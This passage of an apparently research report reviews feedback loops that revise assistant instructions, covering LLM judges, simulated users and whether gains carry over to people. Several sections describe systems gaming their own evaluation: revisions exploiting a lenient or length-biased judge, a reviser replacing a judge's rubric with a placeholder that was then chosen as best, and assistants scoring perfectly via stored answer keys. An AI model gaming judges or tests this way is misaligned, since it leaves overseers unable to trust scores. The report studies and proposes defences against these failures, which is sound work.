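Feedback can also have effects that have little to do with what it rewards. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a simulated user respond politely when a model refused harmful requests, and repeatedly trained the model to answer as it would after seeing such feedback. Although the user praised the refusals, the model's compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent. The unrelated remark "I like Owls" had a similar effect, so the cause was probably the training procedure rather than the model learning to please the user. There is little reason to expect the same effect from a loop that doesn't change the model's weights.

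### Independent judges and fresh cases

The most direct defence is to have a different judge score the result. In the essay experiment, even a copy of the same model exposed the inflation, as long as it hadn't seen the earlier drafts. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) took ten prompts from each of two methods and used judges from other model families to rescore the answers. The method that led with the original judge also led with every other judge.

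Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, compared a strict judge with a lenient one. They used one judge's comments to revise the instructions of four models on Swiss law exam questions, then had the other judge score the results. Scores improved in all eight combinations of model and judge, by between 1.0 and 12.1 points, so the revisions weren't only exploiting the judge that had guided them. But for every model, instructions revised with the strict judge's comments gained less under the lenient judge than instructions revised with the lenient judge's comments gained under the strict one. The strict judge's comments had led to prohibitions and details from particular cases, while the lenient judge's comments had led to more general advice on structure.

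In one comparison scored by the strict judge, instructions revised with the lenient judge got 68.7 per cent, while those written for the strict judge got only 62.6 per cent. Revising against the lowest mark from a panel of judges raised that mark by just 0.8 points, probably because the judges' criticisms conflicted.

Two judges can also share a bias. When Elganayni and colleagues read the ten questions with the largest gains, they found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, but every one was longer than before. Neither judge penalised the length. An outside judge that is also biased toward long answers would not help the email user.

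Changing how a judge works can reduce its errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges tend to reward plausible answers when they have no correct answer to compare them with. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. This works when the judge can solve the problem itself, which it can't do with a preference that the user hasn't revealed. After four rounds of rewording the rubric had achieved nothing, Wahi got the largest improvement in the code judge by making it write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent, which is five more repositories out of 54 in a single run.

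Fresh test cases help guard against luck and memorised answers. Wahi withheld some cases from the reviser, and in the largest test the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the reviser could see and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. This is encouraging, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes. Most of the other held-out sets had between four and eight cases, too few to detect anything but a very large drop. Fresh cases also don't help against a bias that affects every case, such as a simulated user that favours replies containing compliments.

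### Fixed rules, fewer rounds and people

Wahi's system catches some faults without a judge, by checking each proposed revision with ordinary software that no model can overrule. The software limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and tests whether other programs can still read the output. The need for these checks became clear when a reviser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 each time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the system picked the placeholder as the best version, and only a person noticed the mistake.

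Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 revisions. Six had passed both the fixed rules and a model's review, and the system withdrew them only because their test scores dropped, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Fixed rules catch only faults that someone anticipated. For the email user, a rule could check that emails to Sam have no more than three sentences, but not whether the tone is right.

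Wahi also recommends adding a test case that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from an accident in which some assistants had access to stored answer keys and scored 47 out of 47 on contract questions, even though the "correct" answer to one was nonsensical. Without that access, the score was 68.1 per cent.

Stopping earlier gives the search less opportunity to exploit the judge. In the essay experiment, the human marks for depth, detail and style mostly stopped rising after the first revision. *GIER* (2025) tracked five rounds of revision on a task of checking scientific claims and giving the evidence. The share of the relevant evidence that the model found rose by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7 per cent in the first three rounds and by 0.1 in the fourth, then fell by 0.9 in the fifth. Its verdicts on the claims never became more accurate.

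The judge's score can keep rising after quality has peaked, so it can't show when to stop revising. People who rated ten successive revisions in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) disliked long insertions, even correct ones. Expert ratings in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) suggest revising only answers that fall below a usable standard. A fixed limit of two or three rounds is therefore sensible, though no number is right for every task.

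That leaves human checks, which are the only defence that measures what people think. They are expensive, so a developer normally checks a sample. If a fault affects a share r of the answers, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 5 per cent of answers have a fault, a person who reads 20 random answers has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty answer, and would need to read 59 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The person also has to recognise the fault, which is harder with flattery than with a wrong date. It makes sense to concentrate on answers whose scores rose most, or on which two judges disagree. Only the user can check whether an answer fits a private preference.

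### Does it help that people can read the instructions?

Some faults are clearly easier to find in text than in weights. A developer who compares two versions of the instructions can see that the rules about tax are gone, that every explanation must now start with the same phrases, or that half the text is an answer key.

But, as with Grok's instructions, a reader can't always tell what a line will do. The model that reviewed Wahi's revisions approved the six that later did worse. A line such as "Acknowledge the user's good judgement" looks polite and harmless, and its effect shows up only in the conversations. Wahi's evidence also consists of incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many faults a reader would miss. Readable instructions make inspection easier, but the developer still has to test the assistant.

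The wording of a rule may not show whether it is justified. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length. A limit that comes from company policy will also be right for contracts the reviser has never seen, but one the reviser inferred because three failed cases happened to exceed that length may be wrong for the next contract. The two rules can have identical wording, so a reader can tell them apart only if the system records where each one came from.

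## How closely simulated users behave like people

Most careful comparisons between simulated users and people date from 2026. Their results differ on how good simulators are, partly because the studies measure different kinds of resemblance.

### Levels and effects

Level fidelity is how closely a simulated user matches the average rate at which people do something, and effect fidelity is how closely it matches how people's behaviour changes when the assistant's behaviour changes. In a hypothetical example, the assistant writes emails to colleagues for a group of people with the email user's tastes, making half of the emails long and half short. Two simulators stand in for the group.

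| | Complaints after long emails | Complaints after short emails | Average | Effect of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 20% | 40% | −40 points |
| Simulator A | 80% | 40% | 60% | −40 points |
| Simulator B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Simulator A complains far too often, but length affects its complaints exactly as it affects people's. Simulator B complains at the right average rate, so it would pass any test of that average, even though its complaints are unrelated to length.

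The loop depends on the effect because it compares one version of the instructions with another. Let C(s) be the complaint rate among people under instructions s, and let the simulator's rate be C(s) + b(s), where b(s) is its error. When the reviser changes s to s′, the simulator's rate changes by

[C(s′) − C(s)] + [b(s′) − b(s)]

If the error is the same under both versions, as with simulator A, it cancels out when they are compared. Simulator B's error is −20 points for long emails and +20 for short ones, and this 40-point change cancels the real improvement of 40 points. A judge whose bias B(s) varies with the instructions causes the same problem.

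How often simulated users complain still matters in some cases. One that complains about nearly everything is likely to keep complaining after an improvement. A program that revises only after complaints will revise too often if simulated users complain more than real people do, and too seldom if they complain less. The size of an effect can also matter as much as its direction. For example, shorter emails might cut complaints about length by 40 points and raise complaints about missing details by 15. A simulator that showed a 10-point drop and a 15-point rise would get both directions right but still make the longer emails look better.

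*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found that in simulated social science experiments, how realistic the responses looked was only weakly related to how accurate the estimated effects were. Some changes that made the responses more realistic made the estimated effects less accurate. Researchers still often cite realistic responses as evidence that a simulation is sound. Li and Ji's explanation is that a model can produce realistic responses by reproducing which responses tend to go together, but an effect depends on what an intervention changes.

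### Success rates in customer service

Several of the comparisons use τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests from airline or retail customers and a language model normally plays the customer. Software counts a retail conversation as a success if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the assistant has given the required information.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and sorted the tasks into six levels by how many runs succeeded, from none to all five. They picked three tasks from each level, and each participant attempted four of these 18 with the same GPT-4o assistant, playing the customer described in the instructions. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria,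 with about 40 in most groups.

The assistant succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts with US participants. With simulated customers, the average over the six levels is 50 per cent by design, so the overall rates are less than five points apart. The calibration error shows more of the difference:

E = Σ_i w_i · |h_i − m_i|

Here h_i is the assistant's success rate with people at difficulty level i, m_i is its rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of the human attempts at that level. For US participants, E was 15.1 points. On tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore underestimated the assistant's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate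 ones, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

Some of the underestimate may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a 30 per cent success rate in simulation still has a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of the "0 per cent" tasks probably failed every run by chance. Chance explains the overestimate less well. GPT-4o's success rate over all the retail tasks was 67.8 per cent, so further simulated runs of the "60 per cent" tasks should have done slightly better, if anything. However, the overestimate is based on only three tasks.

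The simulation also fitted some groups better than others.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Every Standard American English speaker in the study was White and every speaker of African American Vernacular English was Black, so the data can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

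The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures, but for only 24.5 per cent of the failures with people. In 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, they found the user at fault for misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A reviser that reads only simulated failures would therefore concentrate on the assistant's mistakes and see few conversations with confused users. However, some of the human participants' confusion may come from role-play, because real customers don't have to learn what they want from written instructions.

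*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is a broader study, with 451 people, all 165 τ-bench tasks and 31 simulators. It averages six measures of resemblance into a score out of 100. Four concern how users talk and react, one compares the assistant's success rates, and one compares the ratings users give afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

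The simulators did much better on some of the six measures than on others. With GPT-4o as the customer, the calibration error was 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much worse than the 0.081 between groups of people. On style, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100, against 87.4 for people. It wrote fewer short messages than people did (1 per cent against 29 per cent) and more polite ones (49 per cent against 15.3 per cent). A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a customer and still predict fairly well which tasks an assistant will complete.

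Completing the task doesn't always satisfy the customer, though. When τ-bench's software marked a conversation as a failure, people considered it a success 70.6 per cent of the time. They considered about a third of the software's successes to be failures or only partial successes. Simulated ratings don't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half of the rating scale, and its ratings of whether the task was complete were slightly stricter than people's.

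### Complaints that never come

Most conversations with an assistant, unlike customer-service tasks, have no script. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including emails, travel and mental health. They extracted the user's task from each conversation, gave it to seven simulators, and compared the simulated and real conversations on eight features, including message length and the emotions users express.

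To compare feedback, they sorted messages into types such as praise, complaints and requests to try again, and calculated what share of the labels would have to change for the simulated proportions to match the real ones. That share was about 45 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 27 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 per cent for the fine-tuned UserLM-8b. The role-played simulators praised the assistant much more than real users did. They also wrote more and revealed more about themselves. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when instructed only to be a human user.

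If simulators praise too often across the board, only their overall rate of praise is wrong. The framework provides less evidence about how feedback changes with the assistant's behavior, because it doesn't vary that behavior. Its closest test is whether simulators give more of a certain kind of feedback on the same subjects as real users do. The average correlation was 0.59 for UserLM-8b and between 0.29 and 0.45 for the others, so the simulators reproduced some of the variation across subjects, but far from all of it.

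### When the assistant disagrees

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the user states a position and the assistant either challenges or endorses it. A simulator writes the user's next message based on the conversation so far, and Huang compares it with the message the real user sent. A judge model labels a message as pushback if it doubts or rejects what the assistant wrote or insists on the user's own position.

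Among users who replied, real ones pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of both. It was too argumentative overall, which is an error of level, and its pushback didn't change at all with the assistant's stance, which is an error of effect. The gap between the two effects is

(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 points

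with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −17 to −8. Luna is thus close to simulator B in the example above, with a wrong average as well.

Other models came closer. The figures for real users vary slightly because the simulators did not all answer the same conversations.

| Simulator | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Effect | Effect among real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
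| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 resembles simulator A. It pushed back about twice as often as real users, but it did react to the assistant's stance, if anything somewhat too strongly. A developer who chose a simulator by its average pushback rate would pick Haiku, whose rate was only five points too low. The Claude results come from 200 conversations, so the differences among the Claude models are uncertain.

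Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Huang had a model judge this, and split the results accordingly.

| What the assistant did | Real users pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

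The last row is the oddest because Luna disputes a claim it is supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, in the user's place, objected that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system, which refutes the user's own claim. Luna corrected the user's claim in 10 of 20 conversations of this kind, and no real user did.

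This is a serious problem for simulating people with mistaken beliefs. Its effect on the email user is less clear, since a liking for short emails is neither correct nor incorrect. But a model may still apply its own standards of good writing. If the assistant argues that colleagues deserve more context, a simulator that is swayed by good arguments might drop a preference that the real user would keep without giving a reason.

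The study has several weaknesses, most of which Huang acknowledges. Models assigned all the labels, and no person coded any messages using the study's own definitions. The judge comes from the same family as Luna. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found almost no gap on a sample of 100 conversations, although Claude Opus 5.5 found a gap in the same direction as the main result. All the real conversations come from WildChat. The assistant's stance was not randomly assigned, so the conversations with challenges may differ in other ways from those with endorsements.

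The definition of pushback also matters a great deal. After 21.2 per cent of challenges, Luna replied that the assistant had misread the request, often with the words "I meant". The main analysis doesn't count such replies as pushback, but about half of them seem to be insistence in disguise. If f is the share that are really pushback, the gap in percentage points is

14.8f − 12.2

At f = 0.5 it shrinks to about −5 points, and it disappears when f is about 0.82. So Luna probably reacts less than real users do to being challenged, but the headline figure of 12 points is likely too large.

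### Customers who lose interest

Researchers give role-play participants their goal, so the participants can't decide that they don't want the product after all. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales assistant and parents looking for a spouse for their adult children through a Chinese matchmaking service. The parent paid in 793 of them. As in Huang's study, a simulator continued real conversations from the same point as the real customer. A model then rated both replies from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

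Simulated replies were on average 0.09 steps too keen for customers who later bought and 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The average error across all simulated users fell almost to zero, but simulated non-buyers were still 0.10 steps too keen, and simulated buyers were now 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

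Part of this contrast would appear even with a perfect simulator. For example, half of all customers might reply "busy" at some point while the other half ask the price, and those who reply "busy" might rarely buy. A perfect simulator has access to the conversation but not to the customer's private thoughts, so it would produce each reply half the time. Its simulated customers would therefore seem too keen compared with real non-buyers and too reluctant compared with real buyers, which is roughly what happened after the new instruction. The instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

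Another of Chen's results avoids this problem because it doesn't separate buyers from non-buyers. After a sales pitch, 45.3 per cent of real replies showed the customer weighing up the offer, compared with 75.2 per cent of replies from the original simulator. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. The simulator's error therefore depended on what the assistant did, and was much larger after a pitch. A reviser that compared the two tactics would overestimate how much interest a pitch creates, and might well add "Pitch early" to the instructions.

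### Repeating experiments on people

Researchers can also rerun published experiments with simulated participants. In the 2025 study Rel-A.I., people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it much more when the wording was confident, and slightly more for mathematics than for law. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) gave the same 90 questions to open models.

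The best simulator, Mistral Small, missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 points on average. It missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, while a repeat of the study with people would be expected to miss them by about 3.5. Assuming no differences between subjects would have been more accurate than the simulator, with an error of 4.6 points. Qwen 72B got the order of the 15 conditions largely right, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though its rates and effects were far off. The models are small or fairly old, and the original study didn't publish individual choices, so newer simulators might do better.

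Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 studies of security and privacy. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. Some setups scored above 95 on tests of behaviour, which sounds like a near-perfect match. But the score depends on r, the rate of a behaviour in one simulated condition divided by its rate in the other. For r between 1 and 100, it is

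50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100)

A simulator that shows no effect scores 50, and a score of 95 requires a behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. The formula doesn't use the size of the human effect, so the high scores are good evidence that the simulators got the direction right, but they can't show that the effect was the right size.

### Real feedback is noisy

The fair comparison for simulated feedback is feedback from real users, which also falls short of the ideal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that real feedback contains a lot of information about what users want but is hard to learn from. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two replacements for each, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. A reward model then compared the answers.

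When the reward model could see the complaint, the replacement that used it beat the original answer 89 per cent of the time, and the replacement written from scratch beat the original 81 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison of the two replacements, the one that used the complaint won 48 per cent of the time, and 19 per cent when the reward model couldn't see the complaint. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the stronger model. The complaints may still have helped, because a reward model reflects general taste and a complaint may express an unusual one.

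Training on the content of complaints helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex requests. Even the people who labelled the feedback sometimes disagreed about what kind it was.

Noise and bias call for different remedies. With Huang's figures for real users, 250 replies to challenges and 250 to endorsements would give a standard error of

√((0.205 × 0.795 + 0.082 × 0.918) / 250) ≈ 0.031

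or about 3 points, which is small enough to see a difference of 12 points clearly. With a million replies from Luna, the estimate would be far more precise but still zero.

### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, usually one with a persona. A persona can make a simulated user more specific without making it more like real users. When Liu, Yun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a persona suited to each task, its output rose from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation, and the personal details it revealed differed even more from those of real users. A persona prompt based on the findings of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but the model's overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

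Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a name and a home city. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. This change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so these estimates are not very stable. Prompts based on theories of how people make decisions have worked better. In tests by Li and colleagues, telling models to weigh costs against benefits with limited attention improved scores with every type of persona.

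Simulated users seem to pick up style more than reactions from real examples in the prompt. Huang showed Luna three messages that real users had sent after the assistant took the same stance. Luna's rate of pushback fell to about 24 per cent, slightly closer to the human level, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements.

Fine-tuning simulators on people's messages does more to bring their levels close to those of real users. UserLM-8b was the closest to real users on most of the measures in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, but its training data and some of the test conversations both came from WildChat. It scored only 62.0 out of 100 on τ-bench, probably because it follows detailed instructions poorly. Chen and Huang tested only role-played simulators, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning helps simulators reproduce effects.

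Limiting what a simulator knows is a more direct response to Luna's habit of checking facts. Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's rate of pushback then differed by 12 points between challenges and endorsements, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. Almost all of the change came from Luna correcting its own claims less often. After challenges that were wrong, it still pushed back 52.0 per cent of the time, down from 53.7. The prompt also named the cue that Huang was measuring, so Luna may have just followed an instruction.

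Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, argue that instructions alone can't keep a model from using what it knows, and they build the limits into the simulator's structure instead. *KnowSim* (2026) addresses the related problem that an ordinary simulated user has no record of what it has learned during the conversation. Both approaches could help simulate a user who is new to a subject, but they aren't obvious remedies for a simulated email user who is too easily pleased.

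The last remedy uses written criticism to train the simulator. In Sun and colleagues' method, the simulator writes a reply, a judge model criticises it, and the simulator tries again with the criticism in its input. Training makes the better-scoring replies more likely, so that it later needs no criticism. The average score on ten tasks rose by 36 per cent. On a test of user simulation, the trained model scored 0.930, compared with 0.863 after training on scores alone and 0.575 for GPT-5.4.

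These gains are large for a model with 8 billion weights, but the tests mostly reward replies that look human or fit a role. They don't measure whether the simulator's complaints change with the assistant's behaviour the way people's do. A simulator trained to satisfy a judge can also learn the judge's mistakes, and would then pass them on to every assistant that learns from it.

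## Whether gains made with simulated users hold for people

A simulated user can differ from people in many ways and still be useful to learn from if the assistant then does better with people. To test this, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had people compare the results.

### An experiment in which only the simulator changed

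The study trained the assistants' weights, so it did not test revised instructions. The assistants started as copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each assistant had about 100,000 conversations with one type of simulated user per training run. Two judge models, which were given the hidden goal, supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

The four simulators, described in "How a simulated user is built and what feedback it gives", were basic role-play, role-play with real opening messages, role-play with added personas, and a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. All four used the same underlying model.

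For the human test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online. Each person chose a topic for a piece of writing, such as a blog post about learning a new language, and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side. At each turn they picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there. A tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
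|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People therefore noticed no clear improvement after 100,000 conversations with a role-played user. The interval includes true win rates up to nearly 55 per cent, so the training may have helped a little. The fine-tuned simulator had a clear but modest benefit.

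The human test did not include the two more realistic versions of role-play, but the researchers scored all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant writes the next answer in every conversation, and three judge models not used in the training check that answer against about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
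|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Role-play with personas produced 6.6 of the fine-tuned simulator's 10.4 points of improvement, so a developer who can't fine-tune a simulator may get much of the benefit by using real opening messages and varied personas. WildBench may also overstate the fine-tuned simulator's benefit, because the benchmark and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat, although they use different conversations. The human test doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the gap between the fine-tuned simulator and basic role-play was 12.9 points for creative writing and not significant for maths or coding, so the human result probably wouldn't hold for every kind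 of task.

Making the role-played simulator more capable didn't help. When the researchers rebuilt the persona version with newer models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 per cent of the requirements, not significantly different from the original 57.7. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights led to scores of 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent, with most of the gain between 14 and 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real messages more closely. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that the choice of simulator mattered for a Qwen assistant half the size. All the trained versions improved on WildBench, and those trained with the paper's own simulators improved most.

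Suh and colleagues also got these gains without a simulated user, by training an assistant on recorded conversations, where it wrote one answer at a time. It met 61.0 per cent of the WildBench requirements, about the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one answer to a recorded conversation. In full conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher out of 100. People didn't compare these two assistants, so it remains uncertain how much simulating users helps when real conversations are available.

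### Why success with the training partner proves little

An assistant may score well with the simulator used in its training because it has improved in general, or because it has adapted to that particular simulator. To distinguish between these explanations, Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations and used only for testing. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

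| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because a cooperative user makes any assistant look better. In the first row, training with basic role-play seems to work almost as well as training with the fine-tuned simulator. A developer who ran only this test would have no reason to collect real users' messages. In the last row, the same two assistants differ by almost 10 points, and the people in the study also preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

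But the last row still overstates the benefit of basic role-play. The assistant trained with it scored 11.9 points above the untrained one with a simulator not used in its training, while people had no clear preference between the two. One possible reason is that the same judges scored the assistants in training and in this test, so some of the gain may be over-optimisation that a change of simulator can't reveal. Another is that the people had different tasks. Testing across simulators ranked the assistants correctly here, but it poorly predicted how much difference people would notice.

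In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the assistant trained with that simulator and the one trained on role-play with real openings also grew in longer conversations. Both did worse, but the one trained on role-play got worse faster. In tests with the role-played user, the gap stayed about the same. In the human test, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to rise from turn to turn. This trend is only suggestive, because there were roughly 90 choices per turn and each turn's estimate has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

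### What carries over to written revisions

The most transferable conclusion is that an assistant can learn only from the reactions it gets, whether it is improved by gradient updates or by a reviser that reads transcripts. If a role-played email user thanks the assistant for writing four paragraphs, the reviser has no complaint to turn into a rule. The reviser also has no reason to write advice on handling a reply like "just make it better" if the simulated user answers every question promptly and completely.

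Written revision may even depend more on the simulator. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the scores came from judges that were given the hidden goal, so undeserved praise from the simulated user didn't directly count as success. In the five-step loop, the user's praise or complaint can be the feedback itself, and the reviser may accept it even when it is wrong. But the reviser also has general knowledge about people from its training, so it could write "Ask who the email is for" even if no simulated user had shown that this was necessary. It can't use that knowledge to find out what a particular user likes.

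The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Each training run made about 1,200 updates to the weights. The longest GEPA search described earlier took a few thousand runs of the assistant, and an ordinary loop might revise its instructions five times. With less optimisation, the assistant has fewer chances both to adapt to a simulator's quirks and to improve. One badly chosen sentence in the instructions can also change every answer.

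The assistant's size also matters. A model with 3 billion parameters has a lot to learn about writing a blog post, so it has more to gain from general practice than a leading model does. But a leading model is better at following a written rule, and the experiment can't show which difference would matter more.

Written rules may also generalise differently from trained habits. The rule "Keep emails to colleagues short" applies however the user phrases her request, so if it is right, it should work as well for her as for her simulated counterpart. But a reviser can write the simulator's habits into the rules. "Use the preferences listed in the user's first message" would help with a simulated user who lists everything at the start, but not with a person who doesn't. A developer reading the rules might notice this one and delete it.

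### The same people and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared people with simulated versions of themselves. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model with 8 billion weights
- the same model fine-tuned on all the earlier ratings together
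- the same model fine-tuned with a learned code for each person
- a Llama model with notes about the person in its instructions

The last assistant is most like the methods in this report. Some participants' notes contained only demographic facts, such as age and employment. Others also contained a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

When people saw one answer from each assistant, they chose the personally fine-tuned model 31.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 per cent, the generic model 22.0 per cent and the one with notes 17.7 per cent. The notes therefore made people less likely to choose the assistant. Much of this harm seems to have come from length, because the assistant with notes gave the shortest answers, and its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant after the researchers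 adjusted for length. The content of the notes also mattered, with average ratings of 52 out of 100 with demographic facts alone and 59 with the summary. The generic model's average works out at about 59 too, so the summaries appear to have removed the harm without adding a benefit.

Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, and that notes probably work better with leading models. The notes also stayed the same throughout, whereas a feedback loop would revise them after a complaint. The result shows that an accurate profile may not improve the answers, but it provides little evidence about notes built from corrections.

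The simulated counterparts were copies of GPT-4o, each given one participant's profile. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. On average, the simulated rankings closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the assistants' estimated strengths. The version that held its own conversations put all four in the same order as people did, and the other swapped the top two. These results are encouraging, but a high correlation is easier to achieve with four assistants than with forty.

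The match was much weaker for individuals. Kirk and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. As a benchmark, they compared each participant's own ranking with the order implied by that person's ratings. The last column below shows the share of pairs in the same order, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, which assumes no ties.

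| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 | 50% |
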